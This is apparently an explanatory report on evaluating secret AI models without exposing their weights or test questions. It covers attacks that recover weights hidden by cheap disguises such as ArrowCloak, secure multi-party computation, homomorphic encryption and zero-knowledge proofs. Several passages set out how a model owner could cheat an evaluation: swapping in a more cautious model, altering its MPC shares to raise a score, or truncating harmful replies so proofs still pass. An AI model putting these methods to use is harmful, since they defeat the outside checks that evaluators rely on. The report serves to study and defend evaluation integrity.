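Learning with errors also requires uniformly random coefficients and errors that are independent of them, but in ArrowCloak's rewritten equations both come partly from the same secret weights. The designers had checked that the errors had roughly the right bell-shaped distribution. All 73 of BERT-base's protected layers passed these checks, yet Liu and colleagues still recovered the order of every column.

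The attack depends on having the right public model. With an independently trained GPT-2, it recovered only 0.09% of the order, and the reconstructed model scored 52% on a task with two possible answers, about as well as guessing. A frontier developer usually trains its own base model and keeps it secret, so this attack would probably fail against its weights. But if one version leaked, it could serve as the reference for attacking every later version fine-tuned from the same base.

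### How far cheap disguises can go

Zhou and colleagues asked whether a better combination of the same techniques could succeed. They first consider adding a random number to every weight. This would be secure, but the enclave would have to subtract the effect of those numbers from the GPU's answer, which takes as much work as the original multiplication. A useful disguise therefore needs some regularity that lets the enclave undo it with less work.

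They sort the regularities in seven published designs into four types. Some designs alter a small fraction of the weights, and others add a pattern built from a few lists, as ArrowCloak does. The remaining two types are rescaling columns and shuffling them. Zhou and colleagues prove that any affordable combination of the four, in any order and with any number of repetitions, reduces to

(W + S + L)DΠ,

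where W is the original weight matrix, S changes a few entries, L is the pattern built from a few lists, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. Applying more rounds of the same techniques therefore produces nothing stronger than this one form.

Each part of the disguise leaves some information about the original weights exposed. Rescaling and shuffling never mix two columns, so every original column remains in some form. Changing a few entries barely alters a column's overall proportions. A pattern built from a few lists affects only a few of the hundreds or thousands of independent ways a column can vary.

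Zhou and colleagues tried to copy models protected by five of the published designs and by the combined form. They assumed the thief had the public base model and labeled data equal to at most 1% of the original training set. They tested ten combinations of model and task once each, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| What the thief starts from | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
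| The public base model only | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by the combined form, used as they are | 39.7% |
| The same weights after the researchers' recovery method | 90.0% |
| The unprotected weights | 91.1% |

The second row may explain why the disguises looked convincing. A thief who simply trains a copy from the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them. After recovery, the thief does about one percentage point worse than if the weights had not been disguised.

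Zhou and colleagues found that changing the disguise regularly, as several of the designs do, can weaken the protection. The weights stay the same throughout, so each new disguise gives the observer another view of them, and comparing the views can reveal more than any one of them.

### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious repair for ArrowCloak is to use more secret lists, so that the common part is larger and harder to separate from the weights. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with a sentiment task with two possible answers. The last column compares the amount of arithmetic the enclave does with the amount it would do if it ran all the protected layers itself.

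| Secret lists | Column order recovered | Copy agrees with the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 lists, the copy is useless, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. With 256 lists, the enclave still does half that arithmetic, and the copy agrees with the original about three-quarters of the time. The arithmetic is measured in operations, and running times would depend on the hardware.

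Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns, so that each disguised column combines two original ones, and doing the same to the rows. Against their own recovery method, this reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%, no better than starting from the public model. ArrowCloak also performed well against the attack it was designed to stop, however, and Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their method to the new disguise. They explicitly claim no general security for it.

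Mixing adds almost nothing to the running time. One layer of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's arithmetic took only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest was spent disguising the data, moving them and restoring the results. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave, so an optimized version would be faster. Still, a layer of this size needs only about 5 billion multiplications for the 768 tokens in the test, and a server processor might well have finished sooner by doing them all inside the enclave.

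MOSAIC, a design from July 2026, relies instead on two established hard problems, learning with errors and the closely related learning parity with noise. zkSecurity, a cryptography firm, describes it as running models with about 70 billion parameters at close to the accuracy of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A valid proof based on these problems would be much stronger evidence of security than resistance to known attacks. The proof would have to cover the masks as the finished system generates them, since this is where ArrowCloak's argument failed. Small errors could also build up over long replies, so a good score on a short benchmark would not show that the masking leaves an evaluation's results unchanged.

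### Would this protect valuable weights?

All three studies assume that the enclave works perfectly. The leaks come from what the enclave or the owner deliberately gives to the GPU, so better enclave hardware would not fix them. Single-use masks still hide the test, as they do in Slalom. Fully masking the weights with random values would hide them too, but it would save no work. Disguises that take less computation are only known to resist the attacks tried so far.

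That is a poor guarantee for weights that are expensive to replace. The evaluator could keep a copy of the disguised weights after the test, and any attack discovered later would work on that copy. Such an attack could come soon, as ArrowCloak appeared in 2025 and Liu and colleagues broke it in 2026. A contract might deter an evaluator from trying, but the owner would then be relying on the evaluator's honesty, which the disguise was supposed to make unnecessary.

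The best argument for disguising weights is that many machines still lack a confidential GPU. Xue and colleagues expect data centers to keep their older GPUs for years, and Zhou and colleagues say that many consumer devices lack confidential GPUs too. A disguise that makes copying harder may be better than nothing for a company that wants to put a modestly valuable model on millions of phones. But an evaluation needs only one machine with a confidential GPU, which the two sides can rent for the length of the test.

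## Can a model be evaluated with no trusted hardware at all?

Split execution and disguised weights both use an enclave, so they still depend on the company that made its chip. Two other methods need no enclave: secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which the owner and the evaluator run the model together, and homomorphic encryption, in which the owner runs the model on encrypted questions. Researchers have run language models with several billion parameters with each method, but this took hundreds to tens of thousands of times as long as in an enclave.

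### Multiplying numbers that neither side can see

MPC starts by splitting each secret number into two shares that add up to it. The Slalom example used a secret input of 7 and a secret weight of 5, with arithmetic modulo 101. The evaluator splits 7 into 60 and 48, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101. It sends the 60 to the owner and keeps the 48. The owner splits 5 into 90 and 16 and sends the 16 to the evaluator. A single share reveals nothing about the secret number, like a number masked with a one-time pad.

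To add two secrets, each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder, because the product includes terms that combine one party's share with the other's. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, is to prepare a triple in advance: two random numbers and their product, all split into shares. Suppose the triple is 3, 4 and 12:

1. Each party subtracts its share of 3 from its share of the input, and its share of 4 from its share of the weight.
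2. The parties exchange the results, which reveals the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1.
3. Each party combines these two public numbers with its shares of the triple to get a share of 12 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 35.

| Number | Owner's share | Evaluator's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Weight | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| First random number | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| Second random number | 20 | 85 | 4 |
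| Their product | 70 | 43 | 12 |
| Result | 2 | 33 | 35 |

In general, for a secret input x, a secret weight w and a triple a, b and c = ab, the parties reveal α = x − a and β = w − b. The product xw is then (α + a)(β + b), which expands to c + αb + βa + αβ. Revealing α and β is safe because a and b act as one-time pads, which can't be reused, so the parties need a new triple for every multiplication. Triples don't depend on the secrets, so the parties can prepare them before the test. The method also works on tables of numbers, so the parties can multiply a layer's inputs by its weights in one exchange.

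### Why the other steps take so long

In MPC, unlike on an ordinary GPU, the non-linear steps usually take most of the time. To replace negative numbers with zero, for example, the parties need a separate protocol to test whether a number is negative, because neither share alone reveals the sign. This protocol often takes several rounds of messages. Softmax requires a maximum, exponentials and a division.

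Even multiplication takes extra work in MPC, because MPC uses whole numbers. A system might store 1.5 as 150 and 2.5 as 250. Multiplying the stored numbers gives 37,500, but the correct answer, 3.75, should be stored as 375. The parties need another exchange to remove the two extra digits, because neither can see the number.

The fastest systems shorten these steps with function secret sharing. Suppose the parties want to know whether a secret number is below 50. Before the test, a helper called the dealer picks a random mask, say 90, and writes a table with the answer for each of the 101 possible masked numbers. A secret of 7 becomes 97 when masked, so entry 97 is "yes". The dealer splits the table into two tables that look random and give the answer only when combined, and sends one to each party.

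During the test, the parties reveal the masked number, 97, and each looks up entry 97 in its own table. After this one exchange, each holds a share of the answer. Real systems use numbers too large for such tables, so function secret sharing compresses each table into a short key. Each key can be used only once, because reusing a mask would reveal how two secret numbers are related.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats every non-linear function as a set of intervals with a simple polynomial on each. One set of keys makes the necessary comparisons, and another fetches the coefficients of the right polynomial without revealing which interval the input falls in. On BERT-base with 128 tokens, the steps that FuseFSS redesigns took 56% of the running time in Sigma, an earlier system that uses a custom protocol for each function. FuseFSS reduced that share to 42% and ran the model 1.4 times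 as fast.

### MPC on real benchmarks

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues used Sigma to run benchmarks on several models and compared it with an enclave on a machine with one confidential H100. For MPC, they used two such machines in ordinary mode, one for each party, connected at 24 gigabits per second. They timed ten samples per model. Multiplying those times by the size of each benchmark gives the totals below.

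| Model and benchmark | Questions | Enclave | MPC | Data exchanged in MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, image recognition | 10,000 | 6 seconds | 55 minutes | 3 TB |
| BERT-base, sentiment | 1,821 | 3 seconds | 40 minutes | 1.4 TB |
| Llama2-7B, missing words | 5,153 | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours | 199 TB |

Llama2-7B took 0.053 seconds per question with a trusted third party, 0.054 in the enclave and 12.27 with MPC, which was about 230 times slower than the enclave. With MPC, the two parties exchanged about 39 GB per question. Sending that much data would take more than six seconds even if the traffic was split evenly between the two directions, so the network probably accounts for at least half of MPC's running time.

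Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, and an evaluator could wait 17.6 hours for an important result. But each benchmark question requires only one missing word, and longer replies take much longer because the model has to run again for each token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports running the same model with Sigma on older A100 GPUs, where one token took 22 seconds and a 100-token reply took 38 minutes. At that speed, 5,153 such replies would take about 135 days.

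MPC has had some use in evaluating models other than language models. Rajore and colleagues report that EzPC, the Microsoft software they used for MPC, has also been tested on healthcare models.

### Counting the preparation

The TRUCE comparison does not list any time for preparing keys, but Ma and colleagues do report one. They ran LLaMA-3.1-8B on a 64-token prompt, with a newer workstation GPU for each party. The run itself took 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.5 for Sigma on the same hardware. Generating the keys took another 6.6 seconds and produced 160 GB of single-use key material.

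For a test with 5,153 one-token answers, this comes to about 15 hours of running time, 9 hours of key generation and 825 TB of keys. Sending the parties the 160 GB of keys for each answer takes more than two minutes over a 9.4-gigabit network, which is longer than generating and using the keys combined. The whole test would therefore take about nine days. The parties could shorten this by placing the dealer's machine next to theirs, but two organizations that distrust each other may not want to keep their machines in the same building.

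Distance also slows the run itself. BERT-base took 1.15 seconds in the FuseFSS tests, but Ma and colleagues estimate that it would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer connection.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. Of these, Sigma (2024) ran the largest model with full cryptographic protection, which has 13 billion parameters. One later system ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it. Das and colleagues fitted curves to the published measurements to estimate the time per token for larger models.

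| Approach | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 70 billion (estimate) | 405 billion (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with two parties and a dealer (Sigma), without preparation | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| MPC with three servers (PUMA) | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| MPC and homomorphic encryption, two parties (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, 32 prompts at once (NEXUS) | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
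| Homomorphic encryption, one prompt (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

These figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. The systems ran on different hardware with different security assumptions, and Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems could be compared directly. The estimates for 405 billion parameters are also extrapolated to 31 times the size of the largest model anyone measured.

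The first row looks much worse once preparation is included. Das and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 TB of keys for each token, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. At that rate, sending the keys for 5,153 one-token answers would take about ten weeks. An ordinary server produces a token from a model of that size in tens of milliseconds.

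### What the parties have to assume

MPC requires both parties to know the model's architecture, and the fastest systems also need a dealer, which brings back a third party. The dealer never receives the weights or the test, so the parties trust it with less than they would a company running the whole evaluation. But it knows all the masks, and if it gave them to the owner, the owner could unmask every number the parties revealed during the run, including those that came from the questions.

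Without a dealer, the two parties must generate their random material together or use a different kind of protocol. Ma and colleagues tested two systems that need no dealer, BOLT and BumbleBee, on BERT models with 128-token inputs. Both took about five minutes, while FuseFSS took 2.2 seconds on BERT-base, including key generation. Much of this gap may come from hardware, because the older systems ran on CPUs and FuseFSS ran on GPUs.

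PUMA divides the work among three servers, and any two of them could combine their shares to recover the secrets. In an evaluation, the owner and the evaluator could each run one server and a neutral organization could run the third. Each side would then have to trust the neutral organization not to help the other.

Another limitation of FuseFSS for evaluating models is that Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they say otherwise, because they mainly want to protect a customer's prompts. They note that their method also works with secret weights, but their timings may not include the extra time needed to hide the weights.

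Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that all parties are semi-honest. In the worked example, an owner that deviated from the protocol could change its share of the result from 2 to 12. The result would become 45, and the evaluator could not detect the change. An owner that knew which numbers to change could raise its score.

### Making cheating detectable

Protocols that resist malicious parties usually attach a tag to every secret number. Suppose the parties hold shares of a secret key, 8, that neither of them knows. Along with shares of the result, 35, they hold shares of its tag, 35 × 8, which is 78 modulo 101. An owner who adds 10 to the result would have to add 80 to the tag, but without the key it could only guess that number, with about a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Real systems use much larger numbers, so a guess almost never succeeds.

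The tags multiply the work, and most of the extra cost comes in preparation. Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026), in *PrivaDE*, used such a protocol to let a company judge a dataset before buying it. The company's model runs on the seller's data, and a formula turns the results into a score for how useful the data would be. This resembles an evaluation, except that the score describes the data instead of the model. To make it affordable, they reduced the computation in four ways:

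- The company trains a smaller model to imitate the original.
- They split the small model into three blocks. Only the first block runs in MPC. The seller receives the weights of the middle block and runs it, and the company runs the last block.
- The model processes a representative 50 of the seller's 1,000 images.
- Each side checks a random part of the other's unprotected work with zero-knowledge proofs.

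| Image dataset | Original parameters | Parameters after shrinking | Online time | Total time | Data exchanged for the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62,000 | 4,000 | 45 seconds | 13 minutes | 402 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 272,000 | 83,000 | 66 seconds | 13 minutes | 347 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.5 million | 1.7 million | 15 minutes | 56 minutes | 1,355 GB |

These models are thousands of times smaller than Llama2-7B, yet the parties exchanged hundreds of gigabytes to run only the first block on 50 images. Both parties ran on a single computer, so a real network would add to the times.

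Only some of the shortcuts would suit an evaluation. Testing a smaller imitation would defeat the purpose, since the evaluator wants to know how the original behaves. On CIFAR-10, shrinking the model reduced its accuracy from 37% to 27%. Splitting the model reveals the middle block's weights to the evaluator and intermediate data from the test to the owner. Wong and colleagues accept a split if their attack on the intermediate data can reconstruct only unrecognizable images. This is an experimental standard, not a proof, and it does not cover text.

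Using fewer questions is much more reasonable. An evaluator can draw 50 questions at random and get an unbiased score, though the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for a model that answers half of them correctly. Wong and colleagues also require both sides to commit to their inputs before the run, which an evaluation would need anyway to stop the owner from switching models.

Other researchers have built systems specifically for language models that are secure against malicious parties. Das and colleagues count four in their review, including Mosformer, which needs three parties, and SMASH, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. The review doesn't give separate running times for these four systems.

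### A cheaper check on private inference

Pal and colleagues check for cheating without tags. Their method relies on private inference, which already hides the prompt from whoever runs the model. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions and sets the model's attention so that these tokens and the real prompt do not affect each other. A trusted party has already run the model on many such three-token sequences and recorded the outputs. Because the provider cannot tell which tokens are extra, it has to run the right model on every token to be sure of matching the recorded outputs.

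The outputs work well as fingerprints. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, differences in how GPUs round numbers changed the honest outputs by at most 11 on Pal and colleagues' scale, while fine-tuning a model for one step changed them by at least 471.

A provider can still cheat on part of the prompt. If it skips one of the 131 tokens at random, there is a 98% chance that the skipped token isn't one of the three extras. Pal and colleagues therefore also add one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens, and a small program checks each token's output for the pattern. With this second check, Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds per token under Sigma, compared with 370 for a zero-knowledge proof for the same model.

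The second check is less reliable than the first. The program recognizes the pattern about 99% of the time. If its errors on different tokens were independent, it would make at least one mistake on 72% of honest 128-token prompts. The user could allow a few mistakes, but this would also make it easier for a dishonest provider to cheat.

An owner under evaluation might also cheat and still pass the check, because it could run the right model and then add a small change to its shares of the final answer only. The noise pattern might still be recognizable, and the extra tokens would be unaffected. Pal and colleagues tested smaller, compressed and fine-tuned models, but not this kind of tampering.

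They also assume that the weights are public. If the weights were secret, someone would have to produce the recorded outputs and train the small program without giving the evaluator the weights. Pal and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof for the recorded outputs. The owner would need to produce this proof only once per model, so its computation would be spread over many tests.

### Sending the owner encrypted questions

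Homomorphic encryption suits evaluation because the owner can keep the weights, unencrypted, on its own servers. The evaluator sends encrypted questions, gets encrypted replies and keeps the decryption key. The two sides don't need a dealer.

A toy scheme shows how someone can calculate with a number they cannot read. Suppose the evaluator's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt the digit 3, the evaluator adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key, such as 20 and 5 × 1,009, which gives 5,068. The owner multiplies this by a weight of 2 and returns 10,136. The evaluator divides by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 46, whose last digit, 6, is the product of 3 and 2.

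The random 20 is called noise, and it grows with each calculation. If the owner multiplied 5,068 by 7 twice, the message plus noise would reach 1,127, which is larger than the key. The remainder would then be 118, with a last digit of 8 instead of the correct 7. Real schemes use much larger numbers and more complicated mathematics, but they also have to limit the noise.

Most recent systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of decimal numbers into each encrypted message. A message allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row. After that, the owner has to refresh it with a procedure called bootstrapping, which makes more multiplications possible without decrypting anything. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that each refresh took 368 milliseconds on an H100 and allowed 13 more multiplications.

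CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so the owner has to replace the other functions with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates the exponential function fairly well near zero. At x = 1 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148. A polynomial with more terms covers a wider range but needs more multiplications, and therefore more refreshing.

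These approximations matter for a score because the evaluator is testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. Das and colleagues found that only 7 of the 62 systems run the model exactly, while 40 approximate it and 14 change its design. The effect can be very small. FuseFSS also approximates some functions, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points across 13 combinations of model and task. Kanpak and Unat found that their encrypted model sometimes chose a different token than the original model did.

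### How fast encrypted models run

Kanpak and Unat built AR-HE, which they describe as the first system to generate text on a GPU server entirely under CKKS. In earlier systems, the server sent encrypted results back after every token to the user, who decrypted them, chose the next token and encrypted it. AR-HE chooses the token under encryption. The server has to process every token in the vocabulary each time, because it must not learn which one it picked.

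The main improvement came from storing encrypted results for earlier tokens instead of recalculating them. Together with other savings, this cut refreshes per token from 11,751 to 1,072. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, then took 544 seconds per token instead of 4,715. Refreshing took about 73% of that time. Processing the prompt took another 4,630 seconds, so a 100-token reply would take about 16 hours.

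An evaluator that can stay online could choose the tokens itself, but this would save only 2.2% of the server's time. Kanpak and Unat estimate that refreshing alone would take 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B with 32 tokens of context.

Tests with one-token answers are more practical because the owner can process many questions together. Das and colleagues list 52 seconds per answer for NEXUS with 32 prompts at once, so 5,153 answers would take about three days on four A100s. The same test took 17.6 hours with MPC in TRUCE, not counting preparation, so the two methods may be closer for this kind of test than their reputations suggest. NEXUS also avoids MPC's huge volume of traffic.

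Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and MPC for the non-linear ones. To switch from encryption to MPC, the owner adds a random mask to an encrypted number and the evaluator decrypts the sum. The evaluator then holds the masked number and the owner holds the mask, so each has a share of the original number. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead of these switches by packing two numbers into the space that earlier systems used for one. On BERT-base, it was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as two systems that used only homomorphic encryption. The evaluator has to stay online throughout, and both parties have to be semi-honest.

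Long prompts are a particular problem for models that use attention. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using Mamba, an architecture without attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one A100. This would help an owner whose model already uses Mamba, but an evaluator cannot ask for a different architecture just to make the test faster.

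### Knowing which model answered

Homomorphic encryption hides the questions from the owner but does not show what the owner did with them. The owner can run any model on the encrypted data, and the evaluator will still decrypt a normal reply. The owner can't single out particular questions, but it can substitute a more cautious model for the entire test. Kanpak and Unat rule this out by assuming a semi-honest server.

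Researchers have shown that someone who sees the exact numbers CKKS produces on decryption can use their small errors to recover the secret key. AR-HE avoids this because the user never sends decrypted results back to the server. If the model's owner could use the raw numerical outputs to read the rest of the test, the evaluator should publish scores or the text of replies instead.

The extra tokens that Pal and colleagues propose would work with homomorphic encryption too, but the combination would be slow. They cite a homomorphic system that needs about ten minutes to run BERT-base once on 128 tokens, while a zero-knowledge proof for a model of similar size takes 74 seconds on a much longer input. As a simpler precaution, the evaluator could mix in questions it has already put to the model through its public API. The owner couldn't recognize them under encryption, so a substituted model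 would have to give the same answers as the public one. Approximation errors would cause some mismatches even if the owner ran the right model, and nobody appears to have measured how many the evaluator should expect.

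## Can a model owner prove a score without revealing the model?

A zero-knowledge proof shows the evaluator that one fixed set of secret weights produced the score. Unlike homomorphic encryption, it normally leaves the questions visible to the model's owner.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate, for many kinds of models, that an owner can prove an evaluation score without revealing the model. They were concerned that a company with a closed model can invent its benchmark results, because nobody outside can repeat the test. They used zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check later without contacting the owner.

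### From secret weights to a proved score

A zero-knowledge evaluation has five steps:

1. The owner commits to the weights by publishing a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The two sides fix the questions, the expected answers and the grading rule.
3. The owner converts the model into a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations on whole numbers.
4. The owner runs the circuit on each question and proves that the committed weights produced the answer.
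5. The owner proves the total score.

South and colleagues used the ezkl toolkit, which builds the circuit from a standard model file and produces two keys. The owner makes proofs with one key, and anyone can check them with the other. Each proof includes the same hash of the weights, so a reader can see that one model answered every question. The circuit does reveal the model's general architecture.

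To prove the total score, the owner can publish all the individual proofs and let readers count the correct answers. This takes little extra computation and lets auditors look for other problems, such as a face recognition model being much less accurate for some groups. But it also reveals every reply, and a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. Alternatively, the owner can keep the individual proofs private and publish one more proof that verifies them all and reveals only the accuracy. That proof also has to cover the grading. This is easy for a multiple-choice test, where grading means comparing letters with an answer key, but for a programming test the owner would have to prove what happened when the code written by the model ran.

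A user who later doubts that a company is serving the tested model can challenge the company to prove one of its replies. The company fails if it can't produce a proof with the same hash. It can make the proof afterwards from the recorded question and answer, so it doesn't have to prove every reply when sending it.

Because language models often choose their words partly at random, a dishonest owner could also run a question repeatedly until the model gives a safe reply, and then prove only that run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. The parties can instead agree that the model must always pick the most likely token.

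### Checking a layer without its weights

Slalom's enclave could check a GPU's multiplication with a secret list of random numbers because it had used the weights to prepare the check. An evaluator has no weights to prepare with, so it has to rely on the commitment. Many recent systems use a method called sumcheck for this. Suppose that a layer has the inputs 1 and 2, the secret weights 3 and 2, and the output 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, with arithmetic modulo 101:

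1. Both sides turn the inputs into a line, X(t) = 1 + t, which equals 1 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. The owner does the same with the weights and gets W(t) = 3 − t.
2. The owner multiplies the two lines and sends the result, P(t) = 3 + 2t − t². The evaluator checks that P(0) + P(1) = 3 + 4 = 7.
3. The evaluator picks a random t, say 10, and calculates that P(10) is 24 modulo 101 and X(10) is 11.
4. The owner reveals that W(10) is 94 modulo 101 and proves that this value matches the committed weights. The evaluator checks that 11 × 94 = 1,034, which is 24 modulo 101.

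To claim an output of 8, the owner would have to send a different curve, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. Two different curves of this type agree at two points at most, so the false one would pass at most 2 times in 101. Real systems draw t from a far larger range. For a list of 4,096 weights, the two sides repeat the procedure 12 times, halving the list each time, and the owner still reveals only one value derived from the weights at the end.

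In this small example, the evaluator could divide P(t) by X(t) and recover the weights. A zero-knowledge version hides the weights with random masks. To let other people check the proof later, the owner calculates each t from a hash of everything it has sent so far, instead of having the evaluator choose it.

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. For a step such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the owner proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The table would include (−3, 0) and (2, 2) but not (−3, 2).

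Modular arithmetic creates another risk because large values wrap around. Modulo 101, 7 × 15 equals 4, so a carelessly designed circuit would let the owner use 4 where the model should produce 105. Some systems avoid this by using numbers hundreds of bits long, which is slow. Solberg uses 31-bit numbers and requires the owner to prove that every value stays within limits that prevent wrapping.

The evaluator also has to know who set up the proof system. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses commitments that depend on public parameters made from a secret number, and anyone who knows that number could forge proofs. A group can generate the parameters together, which keeps the secret safe if at least one member is honest, but an owner under evaluation should never generate them alone. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, needs no such secret, but a quantum computer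 could break its commitments. Sable avoids both problems by building its commitments from hashes.

### Why the owner still sees the questions

To make a proof, the owner needs every number the model computes, including the question's tokens. South and colleagues note that the owner can leave the questions and replies out of the published proof. A company could then report its progress on a private benchmark while revealing only the benchmark's hash to the public, though the company itself would still see the questions. They also suggest that a regulator could run the system with an unpublished benchmark, but the regulator would need the model's weights to make the proofs.

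A partial remedy is to release the questions only after the owner has committed to the weights, so that the owner can't tune the model to them. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or how it responds to unsafe requests, and sets the range of results it will accept. The owner then commits to the weights, the auditor sends the test, and the owner proves the result.

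The owner can tune its next model to the questions it has seen, however, so the evaluator can use each question only once. An evaluator with 10,000 private questions could release 500 at a time and run 20 tests. The owner might also refuse to finish a test once it sees that the model will fail, so the rules should count a missing proof as a failure. To hide the questions completely, the owner would have to make the proof inside an enclave, which again requires trusting hardware, or on hidden data, which brings back the overhead of MPC.

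### How fast proofs have become

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove one answer from a network with 3,600 parameters, but 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) for a 250,000-parameter language model called nanoGPT. The proving key for nanoGPT was 219 GB. Each token in a reply needed its own proof, though the owner could generate the whole reply first and then prove the tokens in parallel. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds for a nanoGPT of the same size on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds in a published ezkl benchmark.

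zkLLM, a 2024 system designed specifically for language models, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the missing-word benchmark with 5,153 questions from the TRUCE experiments would take 48 days. In 2025, *ZKTorch* needed 2,646 seconds for a single token from the smaller Llama-2-7B. It was slower partly because it ran on CPUs, while zkLLM used a GPU. It also supports many types of models, including image classifiers and speech recognizers.

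Proofs for much larger models became practical in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a way to check that a reply came from the model a company claims to be running. According to Solberg, it proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. One H100 handled about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 1,024-token windows. At that rate, 5,153 questions would take about 13 hours if each fits in one window and needs a one-token answer.

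*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The baseline is the time an ordinary server with H100s takes to read the same prompt (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

FlashProve hides the weights, but an evaluator would have to choose its settings carefully. By default, each proof covers only one token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. Solberg also points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In a safety test, an owner could exploit this by cutting off the harmful end of an answer.

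Sable proves a whole reply, including where it stops. It took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model without a proof. The proof costs about 6.4 cents. Proving a thousand such replies would take 26 hours and cost $64. Checking the proofs would take a single processor core more than five hours, and they would fill about 140 GB.

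Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. The system is therefore meant for open models until someone adds the missing masks.

| System | Date | Model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | February 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
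| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass | Yes |
| *ZKTorch* | July 2025 | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No |

The hardware differs from row to row, so the table shows only the general trend. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but they timed the main operations separately rather than timing a complete proof.

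A slowdown of 40 to 95 times is still far larger than the few percent a well-configured confidential GPU loses. But it is easier to accept for an evaluation than for everyday use, because an evaluation runs once per model on a limited number of questions. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that full zero-knowledge proofs are the right tool for on-demand audits.

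### Proving a random part of the run

An owner can save time by proving only some of the layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model's run into chunks of roughly half a layer. The owner commits to the numbers that pass between the chunks before learning which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the question and the answer. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving them all.

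Lim and Yong also ran the method on Llama-2-70B. The owner's side took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 chunks on a CPU server with 2 TB of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Three of the five were chosen at random from the 161 middle chunks, so if one middle chunk were false, the proof would have a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of covering it.

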